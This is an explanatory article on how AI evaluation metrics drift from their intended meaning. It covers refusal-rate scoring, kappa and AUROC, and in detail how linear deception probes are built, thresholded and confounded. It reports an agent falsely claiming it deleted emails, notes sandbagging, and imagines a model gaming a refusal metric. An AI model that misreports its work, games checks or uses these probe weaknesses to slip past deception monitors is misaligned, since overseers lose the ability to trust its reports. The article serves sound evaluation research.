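# Operationalization drift in AI evaluations: how a metric stops measuring what its name says, and how calibration checks catch it

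## What an evaluation metric stands for and how its meaning can shift

Operationalization drift is a change or gap in a measuring procedure that alters what a score means while the score keeps its name. It matters for AI evaluation because people mostly want to know about properties of AI systems that they can't observe directly, such as whether a language model lies or refuses dangerous requests. Evaluators instead apply a rule to the model's replies and report a number. Developers use these numbers to choose between models and decide on releases, and researchers use them to argue that a training method worked. When the rule stops tracking the property, the evaluation still produces a number that looks much as it did before.

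Social scientists call the property being measured a construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this vocabulary to computational systems and argued that researchers there tend to conflate the two. One of their cases is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant, so "risk of reoffending" only loosely describes what the tool predicts. Another case is the UK's Universal Credit system, which totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported that two monthly paychecks of £1,000, on March 30 and April 29, could both fall in one window and be counted as a monthly wage of £2,000. Although everyone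 agreed on what monthly income was, the window measured it incorrectly.

### From construct to claim

An invented example shows the links one at a time. A laboratory wants to know how often its model turns down harmful requests, and it publishes a "refusal rate". Behind that number stand:

1. the construct: refusal, in the ordinary sense of declining to help;
2. a written definition: a reply is a refusal if it gives no usable help with the request;
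3. the metric description in the published report: "share of harmful prompts that the model refused";
4. code and settings: a script that sends the model 200 prompts, with a fixed level of randomness and a fixed maximum length, and counts every reply that contains "I can't";
5. the score: 77%;
6. the claim: the model refuses about three in four harmful requests.

Suppose that human readers find 160 refusals among the 200 replies. The script missed a few refusals and wrongly counted a couple of other replies ("I can't stress enough how careful you need to be with step two"), but 77% is close to the true 80%, so the claim is roughly right. Then the laboratory trains a new version. The new model declines the same 160 requests, but it now writes "I won't help with that". No reply contains "I can't", so the measured refusal rate is zero. Anyone tracking this number will conclude that the safety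 training has stopped working, although the model refuses as often as before.

Dell and Rambachan (2026) distinguish two kinds of validity in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists who use AI to turn text and images into data. Construct validity is about whether an operational definition captures the intended concept. Observational validity, their term, is about whether a procedure implements that definition. The phrase-counting script fails on observational validity because its code does not match the written definition. The laboratory's definition also has a construct-validity problem that better code would not fix, because a model too weak to give usable help with anything would count as refusing everything.

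A metric's meaning can also shift when its denominator changes. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on visibility in AI-generated answers, distinguishes the operationalization from the estimand, which is the exact quantity to be estimated, including its unit and denominator. Suppose the laboratory replaces half of its 200 prompts with milder ones. If it had defined a population of harmful requests in advance, the swap changes the estimate and perhaps biases it, but the target stays the same. If "harmful requests" meant only the prompts in the file, the swap changes the target itself, so the old and new refusal rates measure different things.

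Small losses of validity at several stages of an evaluation can compound into a large one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) models the evaluation of AI agents as three stages (generating tasks, simulating users and judging results) whose validities multiply. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic bound, not a theorem, and nobody can measure "percent of valid signal" for most real pipelines. Even without exact figures, checking one stage doesn't establish that the others are valid.

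### What the older literature already covers

"Operationalization drift" is a working label with no settled literature under that name. Several recent papers name related problems. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, defines "AI-mediated construct drift" for English exams that still test unaided writing even though students increasingly use AI for the university writing these exams should predict. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "meta-evaluation drift" for chains of language models that grade one another and become consistent with each other but diverge from human judgment. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) lists "semantic drift across translation" among the ways an AI research agent could silently alter a study's protocol. Most of the underlying ideas are much older and come from psychological testing and metrology, the science of measurement.

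Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic statement of this problem in psychology. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using X only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone offers the correlation as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, another person could reply that X measures academic ambition, and one correlation can't decide between them. The tester therefore gathers more evidence and finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The case for "anxiety" rests on this whole pattern, because constructs of this kind have no single criterion that everybody accepts as the thing itself.

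Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued in *Validity* (1987) that construct validity is the only type, with the other kinds folded into it, and that it calls for several lines of evidence. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) adds that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". In his view, evidence supports an inference from a score, and it makes little sense to certify the test itself. For the refusal rate, this means the laboratory could establish that a score of 77% from this script, on this model's replies, supports the claim about three in four requests. It could not establish once and for all that the script is valid, so it needs new evidence for the new model.

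Reliability, which engineers usually check first, doesn't protect against this problem. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, explain the difference between reliability and validity through two kinds of error. Random error fluctuates around zero and averages out over repeated measurements, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that it doesn't account for. Systematic error remains however often the measurement is repeated, and it reduces validity. The phrase counter is perfectly stable, since it returns zero for the new model's replies every time, but it makes both kinds of systematic error that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts from test theory. It misses refusals phrased in other words, which is construct underrepresentation because the measure covers only part of the construct. It also counts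 phrases like "I can't stress enough", so the score varies with something other than refusal, which is called construct-irrelevant variance.

JCGM's official vocabulary of metrology defines *instrumental drift* as "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" due to changes in the instrument's own properties. A note adds that this drift is unrelated to any change in the quantity being measured. A bathroom scale, for example, drifts as its spring weakens. The definition does not fit the phrase counter, because the counter's script did not change.

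### Three forms of drift

Drift here means a break anywhere in the chain from construct to claim while the metric's name stays the same. It takes three forms, which need different repairs.

Two implementations of a metric can also differ without either changing over time. Suppose one laboratory counts replies containing "I can't", another has a language model (a "judge") decide whether each reply is a refusal, and both publish a refusal rate. On the new model's replies, the first would report 0% and the second about 80%. Calling this "drift" stretches the word a little, but the effect on a reader who compares the two reports is the same. Dell and Rambachan expect such differences to become normal. AI makes it easy to produce many measures of one concept, each preserving different features of the raw material, and they warn that the measures may support different conclusions.

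One implementation can also change over time. The laboratory with the judge may find that the company behind it has updated the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that when the scores then fall, either the system got worse or the judge changed, and the main stream of scores is not enough to determine which. Human raters can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compare two models' answers and may mark both as bad. Of eighteen frozen models, whose software stayed the same throughout, seventeen drew significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 percentage points a month. Since the models had not changed, the rise shows that the voters had become stricter.

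In the remaining form of drift, the implementation stays the same but is applied to new models or new data, as happened with the phrase counter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives a precise way to describe this. Let $y^*(x,c)$ be the correct verdict on a text $x$ under a criterion $c$, and let $T$ be an edit to the text. The edit preserves the construct if $y^*(Tx,c) = y^*(x,c)$ for every relevant text, and changes it if the correct verdict differs. A valid evaluator should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the construct and alter it when an edit changes the construct. The size of the edit does not determine which kind it is, since changing a two-word quantifier can reverse the correct verdict while a full rewrite can leave it unchanged. Changing "I can't" to "I won't" preserves the construct, but the script reverses its verdict. This defect did little harm with the old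 model because that model seldom used other words.

This form is hard to notice because the measure can still produce a smooth, readable trend. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) argues that an educational indicator can stay reliable while its meaning changes, because the behaviour it aggregates has changed.

A falling score may still reflect a real change. If the new model had started to help with all 200 requests, the script would also have returned zero, and only reading the replies could tell the two situations apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of comparisons between two versions of a model. It argues that a judge needn't be very accurate if it is applied in the same way to both versions, since identical blind spots and biases cancel when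 the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. In support, it cites a null test in which two samples from the same model showed no difference. The laboratory applied its phrase counter in the same way to both models, but the errors didn't cancel, because the script missed a handful of the old model's refusals and all of the new model's. A null test can't reveal this problem, because two samples from one model share that model's phrasing.

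Goodhart's law describes a different problem that can look like drift. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the idea to metrics that people use to improve a system, where further optimization eventually stops helping or does harm. If the laboratory rewarded its model during training for a high refusal rate, the model might learn to write "I can't recommend this, but here is how it works" and then comply. The score would climb towards 100% while real refusals vanished, because optimization had broken the link between the metric and the goal. Drift can happen without such pressure, as in the example, where the new model changed its wording for reasons unconnected with the script. The two problems can overlap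 in practice. A team that picks the best of twenty training runs by refusal rate is optimizing for that rate, even if it doesn't quite mean to. The distinction still matters for the repair, because a better script fixes drift, but under optimization the model may just learn a new phrase that the script miscounts as a refusal.

The example is exaggerated, but published figures for deception detection, agreement with human preferences and the faithfulness of models' stated reasoning have changed by ten points or more for similar reasons.

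### One table and the numbers that come out of it

To say how far a metric has slipped, one compares its verdicts with labels from a more trustworthy source, here the human readers. For the old model, the 200 replies fall into four cells:

| | Readers: refusal | Readers: no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Script counts the reply | 152 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false positives, FP) |
| Script passes over it | 8 (false negatives, FN) | 38 (true negatives, TN) |

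Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the metric flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 152/160 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag: TN / (TN + FP) = 38/40 = 0.95. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 0.05. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, also 0.95 here; random guessing scores 0.5. For the new model, all 160 refusals are false negatives and the other 40 replies are true negatives, so sensitivity is 0, specificity is 1, and balanced accuracy is 0.5. Checking only the false positive rate would make the script appear to have improved, because that rate fell from 0.05 to 0.

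Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. With the old model, the script and the readers agree on 190 of 200 replies, so $p_o = 0.95$. The script flags 77% of replies and the readers flag 80%, so $p_e = 0.77 \times 0.80 + 0.23 \times 0.20 = 0.662$. Kappa is therefore 0.85 with the old model, while it is exactly 0 with the new one.

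Kappa can also change when the metric is no better or worse than before. If the script is run on 200 mostly harmless prompts, of which the model refuses only 20, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.95, it flags 19 real refusals and 9 other replies. Raw agreement is still 0.95, but chance agreement has risen to 0.788, so kappa drops to 0.76. The measured refusal rate is 14%, while the true rate is 10%. Caban cautions that the formula assumes two fixed raters who both score every item, an assumption that many evaluations with rotating judges or crowdworkers violate. Caban also cautions that the familiar labels for kappa values, such as "substantial" above 0.61, come from behavioural research with human raters and carry no special authority for AI.

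Many detectors return a graded score instead of a yes or no, and the evaluator picks a threshold. Each threshold yields its own two-by-two table, and AUROC summarizes all of them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the chosen threshold, it can stay high even when the detector fails at that threshold. Suppose a classifier gives refusals scores from 0.6 to 0.9 and other replies scores from 0.1 to 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. If a new model's style halves every score, the ranking is intact and AUROC stays at 1, but no reply reaches 0.5, so sensitivity falls to zero.

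### How often benchmark builders check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the largest look at current practice. It defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. In an earlier trial on 50 hand-labelled articles, the model reached an F1 score of 84% (a measure that penalizes both missed papers and wrongly included ones). Twenty-nine expert reviewers then made the final selection and coded each benchmark against a questionnaire.

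Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about two in five papers gave a widely agreed definition. Exact matching against a reference answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

It is harder to tell how many benchmarks were tested for validity. In their review, Bean and colleagues report that 53.4% "presented evidence" for construct validity, but they count authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Elsewhere they write that the same group "justify" or "discuss" their validity. The three wordings differ in strength, and the weakest, "discuss", is the safest to rely on. More concrete checks were rarer: 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for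 similar phenomena, 32.4% with a human baseline and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues don't report how many benchmarks would have failed a proper test.

The review's own measurements also contain error. Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the number of answer options alone. Agreement that far below 1 suggests the review's percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential ones.

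Some researchers want to put a number on validity instead of arguing for it case by case. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by the review's second author, works with latent factor models, which psychologists developed for human abilities. In the simplest version, model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

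where $\theta_i$ is an unobserved capability, $\lambda_j$ says how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is measurement error. If several benchmarks of "mathematical reasoning" all load heavily on one factor and other benchmarks don't, that is evidence that they share a construct.

When an ordinary factor model is applied to language models, the dominant factor tends to be a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. The scaling approach from computer science predicts scores from size or from a few summary components of past results, but it ignores measurement error and overfits to the benchmarks at hand. Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects capabilities and capabilities produce scores with error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, this model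 fitted better than the ordinary factor model on indices that reward simplicity, and it predicted held-out benchmarks better than the scaling approach.

The method needs many models and many benchmarks, so it is of little use to a laboratory with one refusal counter it built itself. Xiao and colleagues also point out that factor analysis can show only that common constructs underlie a set of scores, or how many there are, so researchers still have to work out what those constructs are.

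## Probe scores: from a model's activations to a detection rate

The refusal counter uses a model's replies, which can work because a refusal is visible in the text. A successful lie looks like an honest answer, so some researchers look for lies inside the model instead. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) it processes as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one property, here whether the model is lying. Researchers often publish a single percentage, the share of lies the probe catches when its threshold allows 1% false positives.

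*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, describes a widely copied probe of this type. Several later papers rebuilt this "Apollo probe", and their descriptions show how many decisions go into the detection rate.

### How the percentage is made

Researchers train the probe on pairs of examples that differ only in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing so. The researcher inserts the same reply after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the...", and leaves out the end of the sentence so that the probe can't use whether the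 statement is true. The label records only which prompt came before the reply. The training data contain no lies, because the model didn't write the replies and the text stops before anything false appears. Researchers hope that the deceptive prompt leaves a trace of intent in the activations, and that real lies leave the same trace.

An implementer can change the prompts, the facts or the tokens used for training and still call the result the Apollo probe. Published descriptions differ on the tokens. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) drop the last five words of each fact and train on the last five tokens of what remains. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say the original probe used every token of the reply except the last five, as do Natarajan and colleagues. For a fact made of twenty one-token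 words, the first method uses tokens 11 to 15 and the second uses tokens 1 to 15.

The researcher also picks a layer and reads activations only there. Von Klinski and colleagues normally took the earliest layer with the best AUROC on held-out training data. For the Apollo probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, this rule would have selected layer 4, where the probe separated honest answers from falsehoods told in character with an AUROC of only 0.645. They instead used layer 22 because it did best on a set of role-played lies, which raised the AUROC to 0.862. They note that the probe's original authors chose their layer in a similar way. If so, the published detection rate for role-play is probably a little high, because the layer was chosen to suit that kind of data.

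At the chosen layer, the activations for token $t$ form a vector $h_t$. A linear probe consists of a direction $w$ in the same space and a constant $b$. It scores each token by how far its activations lie along the direction:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Logistic regression, the usual method, finds the direction $w$ that best separates the two halves of the training pairs. Subtracting the average activations of one half from those of the other generally gives a different direction. Cooney and colleagues tried both methods and a small neural network, varied the layer and other settings, and used validation data to choose among them.

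A response has many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining their scores. The Apollo probe takes the average over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

Cooney and colleagues leave out a model's reasoning before it answers. Other designs use the highest token score, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and the ten that carry a lie score 3 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.3 and the maximum is 3. Using the maximum makes this lie much easier to catch, but an honest reply with one stray token at 3 would get the same score.

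For their own Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues follow the model's reply by asking whether it lied in its last message. The probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no, so it needs no averaging over the reply. The wording of the question is another setting that can change the score. When they asked instead whether the model had been honest, median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.82 to 0.79, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

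The last setting is the threshold $\tau$. Cooney and colleagues run the probe on replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and set $\tau$ so that 1% of these harmless replies score above it. A lie counts as detected if $S > \tau$. The two numbers in "96% detection at 1% false positives" therefore come from different data, the 1% from replies to ordinary instructions and the 96% perhaps from characters in a role-play. Honest replies in a role-play could exceed the threshold much more than 1% of the time, and Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

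### The threshold in the released code

According to an appendix by Cooney and colleagues, who tried to replicate the Apollo probe, the published method computes an average score for each harmless response and sets the threshold so that 1% of the responses exceed it. The released code instead pooled the token scores of all harmless responses and used the pool's 99th percentile as the threshold for whole responses. Cooney and colleagues call this "an apparent discrepancy" and could reproduce the reported performance only by copying it. When they set the threshold from the response averages, as the paper describes, the true positive rate on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

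The share of missed lies thus rose from 4% to 26.8%. The correction moves only the cut-off and leaves the direction, the response scores and the AUROC unchanged. Papers and code also disagree elsewhere in AI evaluation, but few cases show so clearly how much a single line of code can change a result.

The 96% appears only with the pooled threshold, which is good evidence that the code, not the written method, produced the headline figure. The word "apparent" is still right, because Cooney and colleagues worked from their own reimplementation, give the corrected rate for only one dataset, and don't report how many harmless responses the pooled threshold flagged. The original authors do not appear to have published a reply. Cooney and colleagues thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for helpful discussions, but that doesn't establish that he agrees with the finding.

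They also remark that one might not expect this difference to matter much. They report that the original paper had already warned that the choice of threshold is highly unstable and that small changes, such as using another layer, can greatly change the share of lies caught. They don't explain why this difference lowered the rate.

This invented example shows one way it could happen. Of 100 harmless responses, 97 each have 100 tokens and a mean score close to 0, and the top 1% of their tokens score above about 1.0. The other three responses have five tokens each, and every one of those tokens scores 2.

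The pool contains 9,715 tokens, so its top 1% is about 97 tokens. Fifteen of these come from the short responses and the other 82 from the long ones, which puts the pooled threshold at about 1.0. The three short responses each average 2, so they all exceed it. The detector therefore flags 3% of harmless responses, although it is labeled as flagging 1%. This happens because the short responses make up 3% of the responses but only 0.15% of the tokens, so they have little effect on the pooled threshold.

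When the threshold is set per response, it is 2, because the three highest averages are all 2 and so the 99th percentile is 2. A detector that flags only scores above 2 flags none of the harmless responses. Because of the tie, it can't flag exactly one. A lie that averages 1.5 exceeds the pooled threshold but not the per-response threshold, so if many lies score between 1 and 2, the correction lowers the detection rate sharply.

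One would usually expect the opposite, because averages vary less than the values that go into them. If token scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their 99th percentile would be 2.33, while the 99th percentile of averages over 100 tokens would be 0.23. The pooled threshold would then be ten times too high, and correcting the code would raise the detection rate.

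If only the threshold changed, the rate fell because more than 1% of the harmless responses in the real data must have averaged above the pooled threshold. Either short responses with high scores or a few long responses that each contain a cluster of very high-scoring tokens would produce this pattern. The distribution of scores on the harmless responses would show which explanation is right.

### Why a high AUROC can go with a low detection rate

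AUROC could not have exposed this error, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The part of the curve below a 1% false positive rate is only a hundredth of its width, so a detector that catches nothing there can still reach an AUROC of 0.99. That part may be the only one that matters to someone monitoring a model in use, because even a 1% false positive rate on a million honest responses a day means 10,000 false alarms.

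Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, provide an example from AI agents that run errands in simulated shopping, email and music apps. The researchers put the agents under pressure, for instance by corrupting a file or sending a notice from a supposed authority. They then had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare each agent's final report with the record of what the agent had done. In one run, an agent exhausted its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but told the user that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The researchers trained a probe to detect false claims of this sort and tested it on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without:

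| Nominal false positive rate | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

In the top row of the table, the detector misses four in five false claims, even though its AUROC of 0.979 suggests that it is nearly finished. The percentages are rough because there are so few cases. A standard 95% interval around 7 of 37 runs from about 10% to 34%.

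The false positive rates in the table are calibrated per turn (one step of the agent's work), whereas the Apollo probe's are per response. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run, however, and scored each run by its highest-scoring token, so one false alarm in any turn flags the whole run. The runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and 2% would flag about 28%. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the real figures lower, but 1% per turn is still a looser standard than 1% per response.

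Gemini models produced the test runs, but Zhang and colleagues took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, by replaying the transcripts through it. Their probe therefore picks up how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a false report that a Gemini model wrote. A monitor can use that signal, but it is not evidence about what the Gemini model represented when it wrote the report.

The gap between how well a probe ranks responses and how well it detects lies can widen when the lies are unfamiliar. On models that the UK institute had trained to lie, the Apollo probe kept a median AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy at the preset threshold was 0.52, close to chance.

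### What the direction tracks

A probe with a sound threshold and a good AUROC may still respond to something other than lying. The training pairs determine its direction. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the set of facts, the choice of tokens and the layer. An analysis of variance attributed 70.6% of the variance in AUROC to the prompt pair, 2.7% to the layer, 2.5% to the facts and 0.6% to the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

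These are the system prompts used to train the probe. The researchers tested it on the same responses each time. The shares also depend on which alternatives the researchers compared. Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the 2.7% doesn't cover a choice as consequential as the one between layers 4 and 22 in von Klinski and colleagues' work.

The training prompts can determine whether a probe works at all. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that tempts models to contradict facts they know, the probe trained with the default pair of prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the default pair averaged 0.689. The best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those pairs after seeing the results, so that average is an upper bound. A single pair chosen beforehand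 on validation data reached 0.721. An evaluator who rewrites one sentence of the training prompt can end up with a substantially different metric that is still called a "deception probe".

Von Klinski and colleagues tested more directly what such probes respond to. They wrote 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then asked three models questions, once in character and once as the default assistant. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist said that the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, but denied this when answering as the assistant. After filtering and human review, the dataset contained 8,916 responses, half true and half false.

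In this form of the test, a probe could score perfectly just by recognising the prompt, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. The researchers prevented this by placing both answers after the same persona prompt, so the true sentence about the Moon landing also appears as the conspiracy theorist's reply.

They added three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it:

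- **Likelihood.** A long quiz rewards wrong answers, so by the last round the model finds the wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts Nora.
- **Instruction compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the true answer is the disobedient one.

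The table gives the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues count eight earlier probes, but the table has nine rows for them because one appears in two versions. They named the probes after the researchers who developed them, and "Goldowsky-Dill RepE" is the Apollo probe.

| Probe | What the training examples contrast | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
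|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | the same statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou RepE | instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
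| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "yes" and "no" to a question about being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "yes" and "no" to a question about being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Cundy DolusChat | honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
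| Cooney Did-You-Lie | follow-up answers after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | true and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe falls below chance on at least one of the three conflict datasets. All but one do so on the compliance test, where they rank obedient wrong answers as more honest than disobedient right ones. The exception, the Self-Description probe, does well on that test, but its ranking is exactly backwards on persona belief.

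The Apollo probe's drop from 0.862 to 0.438 is roughly what one would expect from its training. Its training labels recorded which of two system prompts preceded a sentence, so a probe that had learned only this difference could not tell two answers apart when both follow the same prompt. The DolusChat probe was trained on pairs that share a prompt, and its score barely changes (0.906 to 0.901).

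The conflict datasets don't fully explain the failures on personas, though. When both answers share a persona prompt, truth also conflicts with compliance, because the true answer breaks character. Yet DolusChat and the Marks/Bürger Lie probe do well in that setting and fail badly on the brackets. The model may therefore represent obeying a formatting rule differently from staying in character. By contrast, the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4 31B, another of the three models, is nearly perfect on all three conflict datasets but scores 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding concepts probably remain to be found.

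Text classifiers have a similar weakness. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested one on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It detected 89% of cases when the texts came from different models, but only 2% under controls that held the model fixed, because it had learned to tell the models apart.

Von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe to avoid these confusions. They trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. They also included questions with an order to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the answer is yes. The false answer to these questions is both the obedient one and the more likely one, so a probe that tracked obedience or likelihood instead of truth would misclassify it. The perfect scores on the conflict datasets are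 weak evidence, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confusions and say the scores are no surprise. The persona results are stronger evidence, because the training data contained no personas of this kind. The probe scored at least 0.900 across all three models and both ways of presenting the answers. But the same team designed the probe and the test, and the test covers only single short answers in models of at most 70 billion parameters.

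### Whether role-play counts as lying

All the persona scores depend on a definition of lying that other researchers dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, even when the statement fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition because a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged receives the same false information whatever happened inside the model.

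Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false when making it. They note that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its statement isn't a lie. So they use their own collection of prompted lies, which includes role-play, mainly to compare detectors.

This disagreement can reverse what a score means. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther represents the Earth as flat while in character. By Cooney and colleagues' definition, "the Earth is flat" is then sincere and "the Earth is round" is the statement the model disbelieves. A good lie detector should rank the two in the opposite order from von Klinski and colleagues' labels, so its AUROC on their test would be close to 0. The Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.328 could therefore be a failure, or it could partly reflect the character's beliefs. The Nora test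 is some evidence against the second reading, since the same probe's scores agreed with arithmetic there almost every time. But the Nora prompt influences the model less strongly than an instruction to be a staunch flat-earther, because it only describes Nora's belief and leaves the model free to contradict it.

The choice also matters to laboratories, which Natarajan and colleagues suggest would prefer probes that detect worrying behaviour to probes that merely flag harmless role-play. A laboratory with that preference would treat high scores on flat-earthers as false alarms.

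This dispute affects the 73.2% less if the characters have a concrete reason to deceive someone, as they do in the role-play data that von Klinski and colleagues describe. A character who hides the truth from another person presumably knows it, whereas a flat-earther isn't hiding anything.

### One frozen direction or a new probe each time

Researchers often want to compare probe scores across conditions, for example before and after training or under different system prompts. They can train a new probe for each condition, or train one probe, freeze its direction and use it for every condition. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions.

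His experiments use a simple game. The system prompt tells a model the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose that a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. There the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe measures. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite. Let $y$ be the true bit, $a = 1 - y$ the prescribed answer and $s$ the probe's score on a rival conversation. A pair of conversations that counts as correctly ranked for $y$ counts as wrongly ranked for $a$, so

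$$\text{AUROC}(s, a) = 1 - \text{AUROC}(s, y)$$

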